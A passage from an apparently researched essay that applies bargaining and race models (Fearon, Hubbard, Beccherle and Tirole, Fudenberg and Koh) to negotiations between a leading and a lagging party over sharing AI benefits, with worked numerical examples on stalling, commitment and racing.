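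- If they wait, half the time the worker leaves for 140. The rest of the time they settle and share 100. The average is 120, which is worth 108 today.

Waiting adds 8 to the combined expected payoff because the worker can take the outside option if it improves and fall back on the deal if it does not. If the firm promises the worker 60 if the option drops to 40, the worker can expect 0.9 × (140 + 60)/2 = 90, as much as it could get today, and the firm can expect 0.9 × 40/2 = 18 instead of 10. A promise slightly above 60 would benefit both.

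This calculation differs from the running example because the change in the outside option is uncertain and the option may become worth more than the deal. In the running example, both sides know what will happen, and the fallbacks add up to 70 next year, well below the 100 that a deal yields. Waiting therefore cannot reveal that the parties are better off apart, as it might for a real AI leader. If there is a fair chance that developing AI alone will be worth more than any joint arrangement, waiting to find out makes sense for both sides, provided that the leader shares some of the benefit with the lagging party. *Randomly Available Outside Options in Bargaining* likewise finds efficient delay in a version of Rubinstein's model where valuable alternatives appear at random.

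The published version of McClellan's paper, *Dynamic Outside Options and Optimal Negotiation Strategies* (2024), also reports that the firm does worse when the worker's outside option is higher today, but better when the option is likely to rise later. This differs from the running example because the firm holds the bargaining power. It designs the offers and has to give the worker only as much as leaving now would bring. Good prospects make staying in the talks valuable to the worker, so the firm can concede less. In the running example, the leader's rising fallback hurts the lagging party because the parties split each year's surplus equally and the leader collects its fallback for as long as they disagree.

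In McClellan's model, the firm keeps its demand constant for long periods and lowers it only when the worker's option reaches a new high. It does not raise the demand again if the option later falls. Real negotiations that work this way can look deadlocked and then suddenly move, even though neither side is bluffing.

### When the threat of stalling is enough

The possibility of stalling can also do damage, even when nobody stalls. *Stalling, Conflict, and Settlement* (Hubbard, 2018) models a plaintiff with a legal claim against a defendant. The plaintiff sues at once and they settle immediately afterwards, even though both know what the claim is worth and talking costs nothing.

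Suppose the claim would settle for 100 after the plaintiff files a suit, and filing costs the plaintiff 10. The plaintiff would net 90 by suing, so it could offer to settle for 90 beforehand. But the defendant does better by refusing and offering slightly less than 90 a little later. The plaintiff would then have to accept, because suing would bring in the money even later. The plaintiff can foresee this, so it files immediately and nets 90, while the defendant pays 100. Both would have preferred to settle for 95 without a suit.

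Once the case is in court, the defendant does not control the trial date. Drawing out the talks no longer postpones payment, so the parties settle. This holds even if the trial is years away, as long as negotiating does not push it back.

In Rubinstein's model, refusing an offer delays the gain for both parties. Hubbard's defendant only pays, so it gains from any delay that costs it nothing, and the plaintiff can end the delay only by paying for a lawsuit. The result also depends on the plaintiff making the first offer. If the defendant makes it, it offers slightly less than 90, the plaintiff accepts, and there is no suit. Reputation can also prevent delay, because a defendant that will deal with the same people again may lose more by stalling than it gains.

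Hubbard supports the model with court records. In American federal cases over defaulted student loans and overpaid government benefits, 48% end with a judgment against a defendant who never answered, compared with 3% of other cases. Neither side had much to discover in these cases, so hidden information probably does not explain why they failed to settle earlier. The pattern fits the theory but does not prove it, because a creditor may not know in advance whether a debtor can pay.

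Hubbard points out that the same structure applies to conflicts between states, with an invasion in place of the lawsuit. In AI talks, the leader resembles the defendant, and the lagging party's equivalent of a lawsuit would be racing or pressuring the leader. The comparison is imperfect because an AI leader also loses something by stalling, which in the running example is 20 for a year without an agreement. But Hubbard's model suggests that a lagging party may act at the start of the talks, before anyone could accuse the leader of stalling.

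### What makes delay wasteful

A rising fallback alone is not enough to make a leader stall when a deal today could leave both sides better off. The most likely additional reasons are that long-term shares depend on present strength, that the deal itself would shift power, or that at least one side has private information.

Long-term shares are hard to avoid for some benefits. A leader can pay dividends one year at a time, but it can't take back published model weights, and a one-year contract is too short to justify building a data centre. If the parties then set permanent shares according to this year's fallbacks, the waiting test applies unchanged. In the running example, the leader stalls whenever the best permanent share it can get today is below 71.5. The lagging party would be better off offering more, but its government may find it hard to defend a share of 26.5 at home when its present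 strength seems to justify 40.

A deal that shifts power can cause delay even if the parties agree for one year at a time. Suppose an agreement this year would give the lagging party enough technical knowledge to lower the leader's fallback next year from 60 to 50 and raise its own from 10 to 20, but a deal signed next year would no longer have this effect. After signing this year, the leader could expect only 65 in each later year, worth 585 today. Waiting is worth 715, so the leader would need 130 this year to sign, but the agreement yields only 100.

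The lagging party would pay the missing 30 if it had the money, because it would end up with 285 instead of 245. If it cannot pay from its savings or borrow against its future share, the leader waits and the parties together lose 40. This problem is likely worse for technology transfers than for cash, since cash does less to change who is ahead.

Ortner analyses a political version of this problem in *A theory of political gridlock* (2017). Two parties negotiate over a policy with an election approaching, and the policy they choose affects their popularity. The winner gets a benefit that the parties cannot divide in advance, such as influence. They may fail to agree, even though immediate agreement is always efficient. Gridlock arises only when the election is near, and it is more likely when the parties are about equally popular, because a small change in support can then decide who wins.

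In Ortner's model, the parties may delay agreement only if a policy that benefits a party also makes that party lose votes. If the party that gets the better terms also becomes more popular, they always agree immediately. The AI equivalent of the first case would be a leader that earns a lot from selling access to its best models but loses part of its lead with each sale. If the income from the deal instead helped the leader stay ahead, this reason for delay would disappear. Ortner also notes that the parties would avoid the problem if they could agree beforehand on how to divide the benefit of winning. For AI, that would mean agreeing now on what the side that ends up ahead owes the other.

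Private information can cause delay even when neither side's strength is changing. *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* shows that a party may hold back an offer to signal that its position is strong.

There is also a family of models in which both parties simply hold out. In Fearon's, only two deals are possible, and each state prefers a different one. They wait, at a cost, until one gives in. If agreement does not come immediately, the expected delay is

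(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

where *x* and *y* are one state's shares of a total of 1 under the two deals, *r* is the yearly discount rate, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the yearly costs to each state of having no deal. Suppose the possible splits are 60/40 and 40/60 and these costs are close to zero. With a discount rate of 10% a year, the expected delay is two and a half years. With a rate of 5%, it is five years, because each state cares more about the many years in which it would enjoy the better deal.

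Holding out does not strictly require such a short list of deals. In an early draft of *Rethinking Bargaining Theory*, Smith (1998) objects that Rubinstein's model gives whoever is making an offer a temporary monopoly, since the other side can only accept or lose time. Smith finds that without fixed turns, parties with full information may wait for each other to concede, and making the first offer becomes a sign of weakness. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* finds that delay is possible when the parties' own actions affect what they receive during a disagreement. That condition seems to fit a leader that can tighten or relax export controls while it negotiates.

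These models show that delay is possible, but they are less good at explaining why it would happen. Fearon's states could also settle at once if one expected the other to stand firm and gave in. Powell argues more generally that a wasteful outcome is a weak explanation when the same model also contains an efficient outcome that both parties prefer. These stand-offs also don't depend on a growing lead, so they could delay talks between equally strong parties just as easily.

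## Checking whether a promise could replace the delay

A leader could sign now and promise not to ask for more once its lead has grown. If it kept that promise, the parties would save the 40 that a year of stalling wastes. But the leader will be strongest when it has to keep its word. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one side will later want to break it and nothing can stop that side.

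### Why a rising party cannot simply promise restraint

Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that war destroys things the two sides could have divided, so some peaceful settlement should leave both better off. He gives two main reasons why rational leaders may still fight. They may have private information and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to the settlement. The commitment problem can arise even if both sides know everything about each other.

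In his model, states A and B divide something worth 1 a year. Each year A chooses a division, and B either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes everything from then on. A's chance of winning is about to rise.

1. From next year, A will demand so much that B only just prefers accepting to fighting.
2. The most A can offer B this year is the whole prize for one year.
3. B compares that offer, plus the poor terms that will follow, with fighting now while its odds are still good.

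Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and A's chance of winning a war rises from 50% this year to 60% next year. War reduces B's payoff by 1, the value of the whole prize for a year. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to B. If B accepts a deal instead, A will give it only 0.3 a year from next year onward, so even with the whole prize this year B gets 1 + 2.7 = 3.7. B therefore fights. An equal split for ever would be worth 5 to each state, more than either can expect from war, but nobody can hold A to it once A's odds have improved.

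B distrusts A's promise because A will be stronger later, whatever A's character. Fearon stresses that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it fears a later attack. His main example is Russia before 1914, when its growing army alarmed Germany and Austria. Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder there, and Austria would have had to put up with it. He claims only that this problem probably made Berlin more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

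*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI, and its author considers the commitment problem the more important of the two causes. But an AI leader that faces no threat has little reason to promise restraint. In the running example, a permanent 60/40 split is worth 600 to the leader, while waiting is worth 715. The leader would want to bind itself to that split only if the lagging party compensated it, or if the promise prevented a response that would leave it worse off by more than 115.

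### What breaking the promise must cost

Suppose the leader promises to keep the split at 60/40. Next year the fallbacks will be 60 and 10, so the leader could break the promise, reopen the deal and get 75, a gain of 15 a year. The promise therefore holds only if the leader would lose at least 15 a year by breaking it, or at least 150 all at once when it does.

The most obvious way for the lagging party to punish a broken promise is to walk away. In his 1998 article, Fearon describes international cooperation as a bargaining problem followed by an enforcement problem. He models enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating once but may then lose the other's cooperation. The threat of walking away would not protect a 60/40 split, because the leader's fallback next year is 60, the same as its promised share, so it would lose nothing if the agreement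 collapsed.

A promise closer to 75/25 is easier to enforce, because the leader gains less by breaking it and loses more if the lagging party then refuses to make a deal. In the next table, we assume that the lagging party responds to a broken promise by refusing any deal for some years and then settles for 75/25.

| Leader's promised share | Yearly gain from breaking the promise | Length of refusal needed to deter the leader |
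|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15 | No refusal is long enough |
| 65 | 10 | 11 years |
| 70 | 5 | 4 years |
| 73.5 | 1.5 | Just over 1 year |

With a promised share of 73.5, the leader would lose 13.5 from a one-year refusal and gain the same amount from the higher share afterwards. If the refusal lasted any longer, the leader would lose overall by breaking the promise.

But the refusal also hurts the lagging party, which would get 10 a year instead of 25. The leader may doubt that a government would bear that for four years, let alone 11. Fearon points out the same weakness in his 1995 model. If the declining state could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms, its bargaining power would not fall and it would have no reason to fight now.

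The equivalent in AI talks would be a lagging party that vows never to accept less than 40. If the leader believed this, it would expect waiting to bring 40 this year and 60 in every later year, worth 580 in total, so it would sign today for 600. But next year the lagging party would rather take 25 than be left with 10, so its vow is no more believable than the leader's promise.

A permanent split of 73.5/26.5 requires much less trust than 60/40. The lagging party accepts 13.5 less this year than under 60/40, and in later years gets 1.5 a year more than its strength would then justify. Even if the leader broke its promise after one year, the lagging party would end up with 26.5 + 225 = 251.5, compared with 245 if the leader had stalled. Doubts about the leader's word are therefore a good reason not to rely on 60/40, but they don't justify refusing every deal.

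Repeated dealings don't protect a party that a single betrayal could destroy. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefer peace to an open gunfight. However long they expect to live side by side, neither can deter the other by threatening to retaliate later, because the victim would be dead. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage would put the lagging party in a similar position.

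*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question what recourse others would have if a party with unilateral control of AI development broke an agreement. Even a smaller lead can weaken any penalty that depends on the lagging party's own strength. One option is money held by a third party, which could raise the cost of a breach without depending on that strength.

### When sharing itself shifts power

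The promises above concern agreements that leave next year's fallbacks unchanged. Fearon also discusses bargaining over sources of strength, such as strategic territory. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finnish government refused to give them up, largely because it feared he would use them to press for more. Fearon suggests that this may have contributed to a war that both countries wanted to avoid.

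Technical knowledge could play the same role in AI talks. In the earlier example of a technology transfer, a deal signed today changes next year's fallbacks from 60 and 10 to 50 and 20, and the later shares from 75/25 to 65/35. A deal signed next year would not have this effect. Even if the leader takes the whole 100 this year, signing now is worth 685 to it and waiting is worth 715, so it stalls unless the lagging party can offer another 30.

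In this case, the lagging party is the one that cannot make a binding promise. If it could promise that, after receiving the knowledge, it would leave the leader 70 a year, the leader would get 730 in total and the lagging party 270, and both would prefer this to waiting. The same is true of any yearly share for the leader between about 68.3 and 72.8 after the transfer. But once the lagging party has the knowledge, its stronger fallback lets it insist on 35 a year for itself, and the leader cannot take the knowledge back.

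The leader gains by stalling only if sharing would weaken it more this year than next. If a deal signed next year would shift power just as much, the leader could get at most 685 by signing in any year. Waiting a year would be worth at most 40 + 0.9 × 685 = 656.5, so the leader would do better to take the 685 now. That condition might hold during a short burst of rapid progress in which one side pulls away. It is less likely to hold if progress is steady, because knowledge shared next year would also narrow the gap.

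A rising state can also give away some of its strength instead of making a promise. Fearon argues that such a state may want to transfer some of the sources of its new power, because this can prevent an attack on it. He interprets "compensation" in European diplomacy in this way. A state that gained territory was under pressure to let its rivals make gains too.

An AI leader could do the same by sharing enough capability to keep next year's fallbacks at, say, 45 and 25. The difference between them would still be 20, so a 60/40 split would match the parties' actual strength and need no promise. But even if the leader took all of this year's 100, its total would be only 640, which is 75 less than if it waited. It would accept this only to avoid a response that would reduce its total by more than 75.

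### Small steps and sudden jumps

A deal that shifts power can still succeed. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states that divide territory, where the current division determines each state's odds in a later war. In each period one state proposes a division, and the other accepts it or fights.

Fearon finds that the weaker state does not fight at once, even though any concession will lead to further demands. This holds if the states can divide the territory as finely as they like and the odds of winning a war change smoothly with the division, because the proposing state can then always find a demand small enough that the other would rather accept than fight. When the proposing state is taking territory, the result is a long series of small concessions, often called "salami tactics".

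These concessions are much smaller than they would be if territory had no effect on power. Let *c* be the cost of war to the conceding state and *d* the discount factor. If power is fixed, the proposing state can immediately demand *c*(1 − *d*) more territory than its odds of winning alone would justify. If its odds of winning equal its share of the territory, it can take only *c*(1 − *d*)² in each period. When *c* is 1 and *d* is 0.9, these amounts are 10% and 1% of the territory, so the state needs ten periods to gain what it could otherwise take at once.

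The outcome depends on how strongly territory affects the odds. If a small gain in territory greatly improves a state's odds when the two sides are nearly equal, the state that starts out larger may gradually absorb its rival. If the effect is weak, the two sides move towards a stable balance. It is unclear which case AI resembles. A lagging party might use a small transfer to speed up its own research and end up with a much larger gain, which would make even modest sharing risky for the leader.

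Sudden jumps are different. In Fearon's example, a river separates two states, and a foothold on the far bank makes a quick conquest possible. The state asked to give up that foothold may prefer to fight, because its rival cannot promise not to exploit it. The same can happen if the territory comes in pieces that the states cannot divide further.

In Fearon's model, a jump of any size in one side's chance of winning can cause war if the states care enough about the future. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that this result depends on assuming that war causes a one-time loss, which becomes trivial next to the value of an endless future. If war instead destroys a fixed fraction of the benefits, only a large jump is certain to lead to fighting. If the fraction is 20%, for example, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points.

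The running example has a similar pattern, with stalling in place of war. Each row of the next table assumes the agreement still yields 100 a year and the leader takes all 100 in the first year.

| Fallbacks next year if they sign now (leader, lagging party) | Leader's later share | Most the leader can get by signing now | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 10 (no shift) | 75 | 775 | Sign |
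| 55, 15 | 70 | 730 | Sign |
| 50, 20 | 65 | 685 | Stall |
| 45, 25 | 60 | 640 | Stall |

The leader can accept a deal that narrows the difference between the fallbacks by up to about 13.3. In the original example, the difference narrows by 20, from 50 to 30, so the leader stalls. If the parties shared half as much knowledge, it would narrow by only 10 and they could agree.

A leader that refuses to hand over its best model might still train some foreign engineers or release an older system. The half-sized deal may be worth less than 100 a year, which would make it harder for the lagging party to compensate the leader.

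Small steps may also be hard to design. A developer either publishes a model's weights or does not. Chips, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods are of limited use without one another, as Dennis and colleagues explain, so the size of a step can depend on what the recipient already has. A shipment of chips adds little AI capability in a country that lacks all four, but might add a great deal in one that lacks only the chips.

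### Which benefits shift power

Model weights are among the benefits most likely to shift power, because the recipient can adapt them and keep using them after relations break down. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), open weights spread the capacity to develop, govern and benefit from AI beyond a small group of established developers. The framework presents this as an advantage, but it weakens a leader whose bargaining strength depends on belonging to that small group.

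Knowledge of training methods is just as hard to take back. But Dennis and colleagues point out that many developers who learn how to train an advanced model still lack the computing power and data to do it. The leader therefore has less to fear from sharing methods with a poor country than with a close rival, which is also the party most likely to want them.

Chips matter even when both sides have equally good models. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that a state with more computing power could run more AI research assistants and so improve its algorithms faster. It could also deploy its models more widely, for economic or military advantage. A leader that shared its models but kept most of the chips would therefore keep part of its lead. The paper adds that even with full equality in general-purpose AI, other causes could still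 produce destabilising shifts in power.

How the leader provides computing power matters a lot. If it ships chips, the recipient controls them, whereas Dennis and colleagues note that the leader can adjust or withdraw cloud access as needed. The recipient may still train a model or learn skills that it keeps after the access ends, so even cloud access can shift power, though probably less than a gift of the same hardware.

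Access to a finished model through the developer's service is also easy to withdraw. It can help a rival that trains its own models on the outputs, but it can also shift power towards the leader by making the recipient dependent.

Suppose that signing today makes the lagging party so dependent that its fallback next year is 5 instead of 10. The leader's later share then rises to 77.5, leaving the lagging party 22.5 a year, worth 202.5 today. The lagging party needs at least 42.5 this year to do as well as it would if the leader stalled. The leader could give that much and still end up with 755, so dependency of this size doesn't have to prevent a deal. But because of it, the lagging party should ask for more at the start, when it can still refuse.

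Cash usually shifts power less than technology does, but Dennis and colleagues point out that recipients can spend it on AI resources. How much this matters depends on what they can buy. A rich country that already has access to advanced chips could turn a large payment into computing power fairly quickly. A country under export controls would find this harder, because money is not its main constraint.

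Medicines developed with AI probably shift power least. They improve health without giving the recipient more control over AI, although they may free up part of the health budget. The same is true of many AI tools for farming or schools, as long as the recipient can replace them if the supplier withdraws.

The lagging party can keep weights, chips and technical knowledge even if the leader later breaks its word, but the leader has the strongest reason to stall over sharing these. The leader risks less of its lead by offering cloud access or model subscriptions, but their future value depends on a promise it may not keep.

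Yearly cash payments avoid much of this problem. The recipient keeps what it has already received, and the leader can agree to each payment without giving up much of its advantage. If a leader stalls over cash as well as technology, fear of strengthening its rival is probably not the main reason.

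## Predicting whether the lagging party will race

If the leader stalls for a year, the lagging party has a year to improve the fallback that will determine its share. It may race, spending to gain capability faster than it would if bargaining position did not matter. This can make sense for the lagging party even if the spending does not increase the total benefits an agreement would produce.

### The price of a better fallback

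In the running example, next year's fallbacks are 60 and 10, and the lagging party gets 25 a year. Suppose a crash programme this year would raise its fallback from 10 to 20. The surplus would shrink to 20 and the split would become 70/30, so the lagging party would gain 5 a year from next year on, worth 5 × 0.9/0.1 = 45 today. It should spend up to 45 on the programme, even though the agreement still yields 100 and neither party will use its fallback once they sign.

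The leader has the same incentive, because raising its own fallback by 10 also gains it 5 a year. In the next table, the assumed cost of such a programme is 30 for either party.

| | Leader's total | Lagging party's total | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 715 | 245 | 960 |
| Only the lagging party races | 670 | 260 | 930 |
| Only the leader races | 730 | 200 | 930 |
| Both race | 685 | 215 | 900 |

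The parties face a prisoner's dilemma. Each ends up 15 better off by racing, whatever the other side does. But if both race, the fallbacks are 70 and 20, the split is still 75/25, and each party is 30 worse off than if neither had raced.

In this example, the threat of racing would not persuade the leader to sign now, because the leader gets 670 by waiting even if the lagging party races, but only 600 by signing a permanent 60/40 split. To make stalling unprofitable, the lagging party would have to raise its fallback to about 36. It may also struggle to pay for a programme costing 45, since it receives only 20 this year if the leader stalls and would need savings or loans for most of the cost.

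Yearly deals prevent the delay but leave the lagging party with a motive to race. The parties would split this year's benefits 60/40, but next year's shares would still depend on next year's fallbacks, so an extra 10 would still be worth 45 to the lagging party. It would also have 40 to spend on racing this year instead of 20.

Agreeing permanent shares now removes the lagging party's motive to race, because later fallbacks no longer affect what anyone gets. This works only to the extent that the lagging party trusts the deal. If it saw a one-in-three chance that the leader would reopen the terms next year, the same improvement in its fallback would be worth 15, and a programme costing less than that would still be worthwhile.

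The prospect of a deal can also reduce racing. If the parties never expected to agree, an extra 10 a year would be worth 90 to the lagging party, twice as much as when they expect to sign next year. But if the programme takes customers from the leader, raising the lagging party's fallback by 10 a year and lowering the leader's by the same amount, the lagging party's share under a deal also rises by 10 a year, so expecting a deal does not weaken its motive to race.

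The equal-surplus rule also gives the lagging party little reason to prefer useful investments. If it spent its money on something that raised the yearly total from 100 to 110, it would get 5 of the extra 10, the same gain it gets by raising its fallback by 10.

### What postponed climate talks did to incentives

Climate negotiators have faced a similar problem. The 2009 Copenhagen conference ended without binding commitments to cut emissions and left them to later talks. Beccherle and Tirole (2011), in *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, argue that such a delay does harm beyond the extra pollution, because countries also use the time to improve their bargaining positions.

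In their model, two regions choose climate policies now and negotiate later. A region that invests in dirty equipment or sets lax standards will find it more expensive to cut emissions at the time of the talks. If the talks fail, each region emits as much as suits it. If they succeed, the regions choose the emissions that are best for both together, and one compensates the other according to their fallbacks and bargaining power. Three effects push the regions towards dirtier policies:

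- **Brinkmanship.** A region that has made itself likely to pollute heavily without a deal lowers the other's fallback, and can extract more from it. This effect is strongest for a region with a lot of bargaining power facing one that pollution hurts badly.
- **Effort substitution.** A region's share depends partly on how well it would do if the talks failed. In that case it would pollute more, so clean equipment would be less useful to it, and it buys less of that equipment beforehand. This matters most for a region with little bargaining power.
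- **Raising a rival's cost.** If each extra tonne of pollution does more damage than the last, a region that is bound to pollute heavily gives the other a reason to cut its own emissions even without a deal. The polluting region's fallback improves.

A model of green investment in an earlier version by Beccherle and Tirole (2010) shows how large the loss can be. Suppose that making a fraction *X* of industry clean before the talks costs *X*²/2, and that cleaning a fraction *Y* of the rest afterwards costs *Y*²/2 per unit of industry left. Each unit of pollution does 0.25 of damage to each of two equally strong regions. In the first period, each region cleans 37.5% of its industry if they agree at the start, about 21.9% if they never expect to negotiate, and only 20.3% if they expect to negotiate later. The later deal still cuts pollution well below the no-deal level, but leaves it more than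 a quarter higher than an immediate deal would have.

Small countries behave the same way in this model. A small country has little bargaining power, but nearly all the harm from its pollution falls on others, so brinkmanship remains worthwhile. In some versions of the model, however, brinkmanship and effort substitution together leave early investment the same as it would be without talks, so delay does not always make it worse.

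An AI developer could practise brinkmanship by giving away models that compete with those the leader sells, which would lower the leader's fallback. Effort substitution in AI would mean spending money on a domestic copy of a model that the deal would supply anyway, instead of on staff and data that would make the deal more valuable. Raising a rival's cost is harder to apply to AI, since the lagging party would have to commit to so much capacity that the leader cut back its own. The waste is probably smaller in AI than in climate policy, because a model built to impress negotiators can still be useful after they sign.

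### Racing when the danger is shared

A party may also race, or hold back, because of what AI itself might do. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from zero to a maximum of one. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, below that maximum. Once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by keeping the more advanced firm's capability level with safety research.

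Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which that profit falls as its rival's capability grows. The outcome depends on the disaster rate, a single number that measures how dangerous racing is. The last column uses α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5.

| Disaster rate | Outcome | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | The firms race and cannot sustain pacing | Below 0.5 |
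| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing can sustain itself | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing can sustain itself, but universal racing cannot | Above 1 |

The lower cutoff is the level of danger above which both firms do better by pacing together than by racing together. Pacing slows the growth of their profits, so it is worthwhile only if the danger is large enough. The upper cutoff is the level above which a firm would slow down even if its rival were certain to race. This cutoff is higher because a firm that slows down alone loses ground to its rival as well as giving up growth. Between the cutoffs, both firms would prefer to pace together, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows until its rival catches up, and then has to race anyway, gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with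 0.3448 from racing at once.

Even in the equilibrium with pacing, the follower races at full speed until it has caught up. If safety is not too far behind, the leader waits in the meantime, and the two then pace together. If the follower slowed down, waiting would be less attractive to the leader. A lagging party that races may therefore still be willing to accept limits once it has caught up, and a leader that treats the racing as proof of bad faith could miss a deal. But the leader would have to give up its lead to find out, and a party that is stalling because its lead is growing may be reluctant to do that.

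Fudenberg and Koh do not model a negotiation over benefits, but their cutoffs suggest how one would affect racing. Since the equal-surplus rule gives both fallbacks the same weight, suppose that upcoming talks add 0.5 to both α and β. The lower cutoff stays at 0.5, but the upper one rises from 1 to 1.25. At a disaster rate of 1.1, two firms can now get stuck in a race, which was not possible without the talks. In this example, expecting to bargain later makes restraint more fragile, though still possible.

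Secrecy also makes restraint fragile. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can hide a new model for a fixed lag before releasing it. A firm that breaks an understanding to pace can then build a lead before its rival responds. If the danger is in the middle range and stays below the upper cutoff, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. With a discount rate of 3 and the other figures above, the longest tolerable lag is about 0.61 units of the model's time at a constant disaster rate of 0.9, and about 0.20 at a rate of 0.7. These units do not correspond to months, but the less dangerous the technology is, the sooner each side must be able to see what the other has built for pacing to survive.

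Better information can backfire in other circumstances. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study firms that cannot restart once they stop. Each firm suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can prevent both from stopping at once, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped becomes less risky. Speeding up detection further restores the outcome in which both stop at once. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise finds that verifying research slows a race during development but makes the final stage less stable. Its two players deploy too early even if each fully counts its own loss from a disaster, because neither counts the other's.

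### A leader that pauses and a follower that does not

The race model by Roussel and colleagues also covers a moratorium on superintelligence. Each of two states either pauses or races. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the AI, which is a disaster for both. The model has four kinds of outcome. Both states may pause, both may race, or each may want to do whatever the other does. In the fourth, the frontrunner pauses because it is likely to win anyway, and the laggard races because that is its only real chance of winning.

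Their formulas show when this happens. Suppose that a safe win is worth 1 and the winner takes everything, that a capability gap is a fairly reliable guide to who will win, and that the frontrunner has a 90% chance of winning if both states move at the same pace. If the frontrunner pauses, the laggard raises its own chance from 10% to about 33% by racing.

- If the cost of disaster is below about 1, both states race.
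- If it is between about 1 and 3.7, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.
- If it is above about 3.7, both pause.

If the loser of a safe race receives 30% of what the winner gets, the laggard pauses alongside the frontrunner once the harm from a disaster exceeds about 2.3, instead of 3.7. Sharing benefits with the loser can therefore reduce racing even if it does nothing to make AI safer. But the laggard has to believe the promise to share before the race is over, and a leader who stalls is delaying the agreement that would make that promise believable.

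Roussel and colleagues treat the race as a single decision, so neither state can respond when it sees the other pausing or catching up. They also point out that a state's estimate of the danger matters more than the true danger, so a government that dismisses it will race in conditions where a worried one would stop.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states would be wrong to see a race to superintelligence as a prisoner's dilemma. For the sake of argument, they accept the two assumptions behind the usual case for racing: that superintelligence would give whoever builds it first a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put survival first. But a system that could overwhelm a great power's armed forces would also threaten its developer if the developer lost control of it. Rivals would have reason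 to attack the project before it was finished, and the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions.

Given those dangers, they argue, each state would rather not race as long as the other does not. This is a trust dilemma, because each would still race if it expected the other to. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race 1, while racing alone is worth 2 and holding back alone is worth 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, it can expect 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. It should hold back if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, *p* would have to be above 50%. Verification can therefore be far from perfect if a race would be much worse than mutual restraint.

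Researchers disagree about which game describes the race. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon call it a prisoner's dilemma, a label that Katzke and Futerman reject. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds growing risks from misuse, misalignment and proliferation to a model of the race and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation. Which game applies seems to depend mainly on how much shared danger the modeler includes in the payoffs.

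A shared expected loss of just over 15 is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma in the racing table above into a trust dilemma. Suppose that both parties face an expected loss of 20 as soon as either races, and that a second racer adds no danger because only the frontier matters. The lagging party then gets 240 by racing alone, less than the 245 it gets if nobody races. If the leader races, the lagging party gets 195 by racing too and 180 by holding back. The leader's choices follow the same pattern.

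Most of what an AI benefit-sharing agreement covers may not pose even that much danger. A better translation model or another data centre improves a country's fallback without threatening anyone's survival. Katzke and Futerman doubt that states could control AI in general, because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Their argument against racing to superintelligence is convincing if one accepts its assumptions, but it gives a lagging party little reason not to build up ordinary AI capability before a negotiation.

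### When the follower gives up

Economists have long known that the follower in a research race may stop trying. In *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trace this work to Harris and Vickers, who in 1987 modelled races as a series of separate battles. An early win can turn an even contest into a lopsided one. The side behind spends less because it will probably lose, and the side ahead can then spend less too.

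A best-of-three contest for a prize of 100 illustrates this. In each battle, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending.

1. In the first battle, each side spends about 16.4.
2. In the second, the loser of the first spends only 4.7. Winning would merely get it into a deciding battle, and a place in that battle is worth just 25 after its expected costs. The other side spends 14.1 and wins the contest three times out of four.
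3. If there is a deciding battle, each side spends 25.

Deng and colleagues show that discouragement can be even stronger in a tug-of-war, where a side wins by getting far enough ahead. As the lead grows, the follower gives up almost completely, even if the finish is many battles away.

Bargaining gives a follower a reason to continue that these contests lack, so a leader with a large lead may still provoke a race by stalling. In the running example, the lagging party gains 5 a year for each 10 it adds to its fallback, whether it trails by 20 or by 50, and it doesn't have to overtake the leader to do so. Deng and colleagues also mention research showing that intermediate prizes can keep a follower trying, and a better share in the next negotiation is one such prize. The lagging party should give up only if improving its fallback becomes too expensive, or if the fallbacks already add up to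 100, leaving nothing to negotiate over.

Discouragement is also weaker when leads do not last. Deng and colleagues find that both sides keep spending heavily if the follower always has a good chance of reversing the lead, for instance because conditions sometimes reset the contest. In AI, a new training method that made existing models obsolete could cause such a reset. They also cite Gelder's finding that a player who falls behind may fight much harder than the frontrunner if losing carries a severe penalty. A country that expects a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage faces such a penalty.

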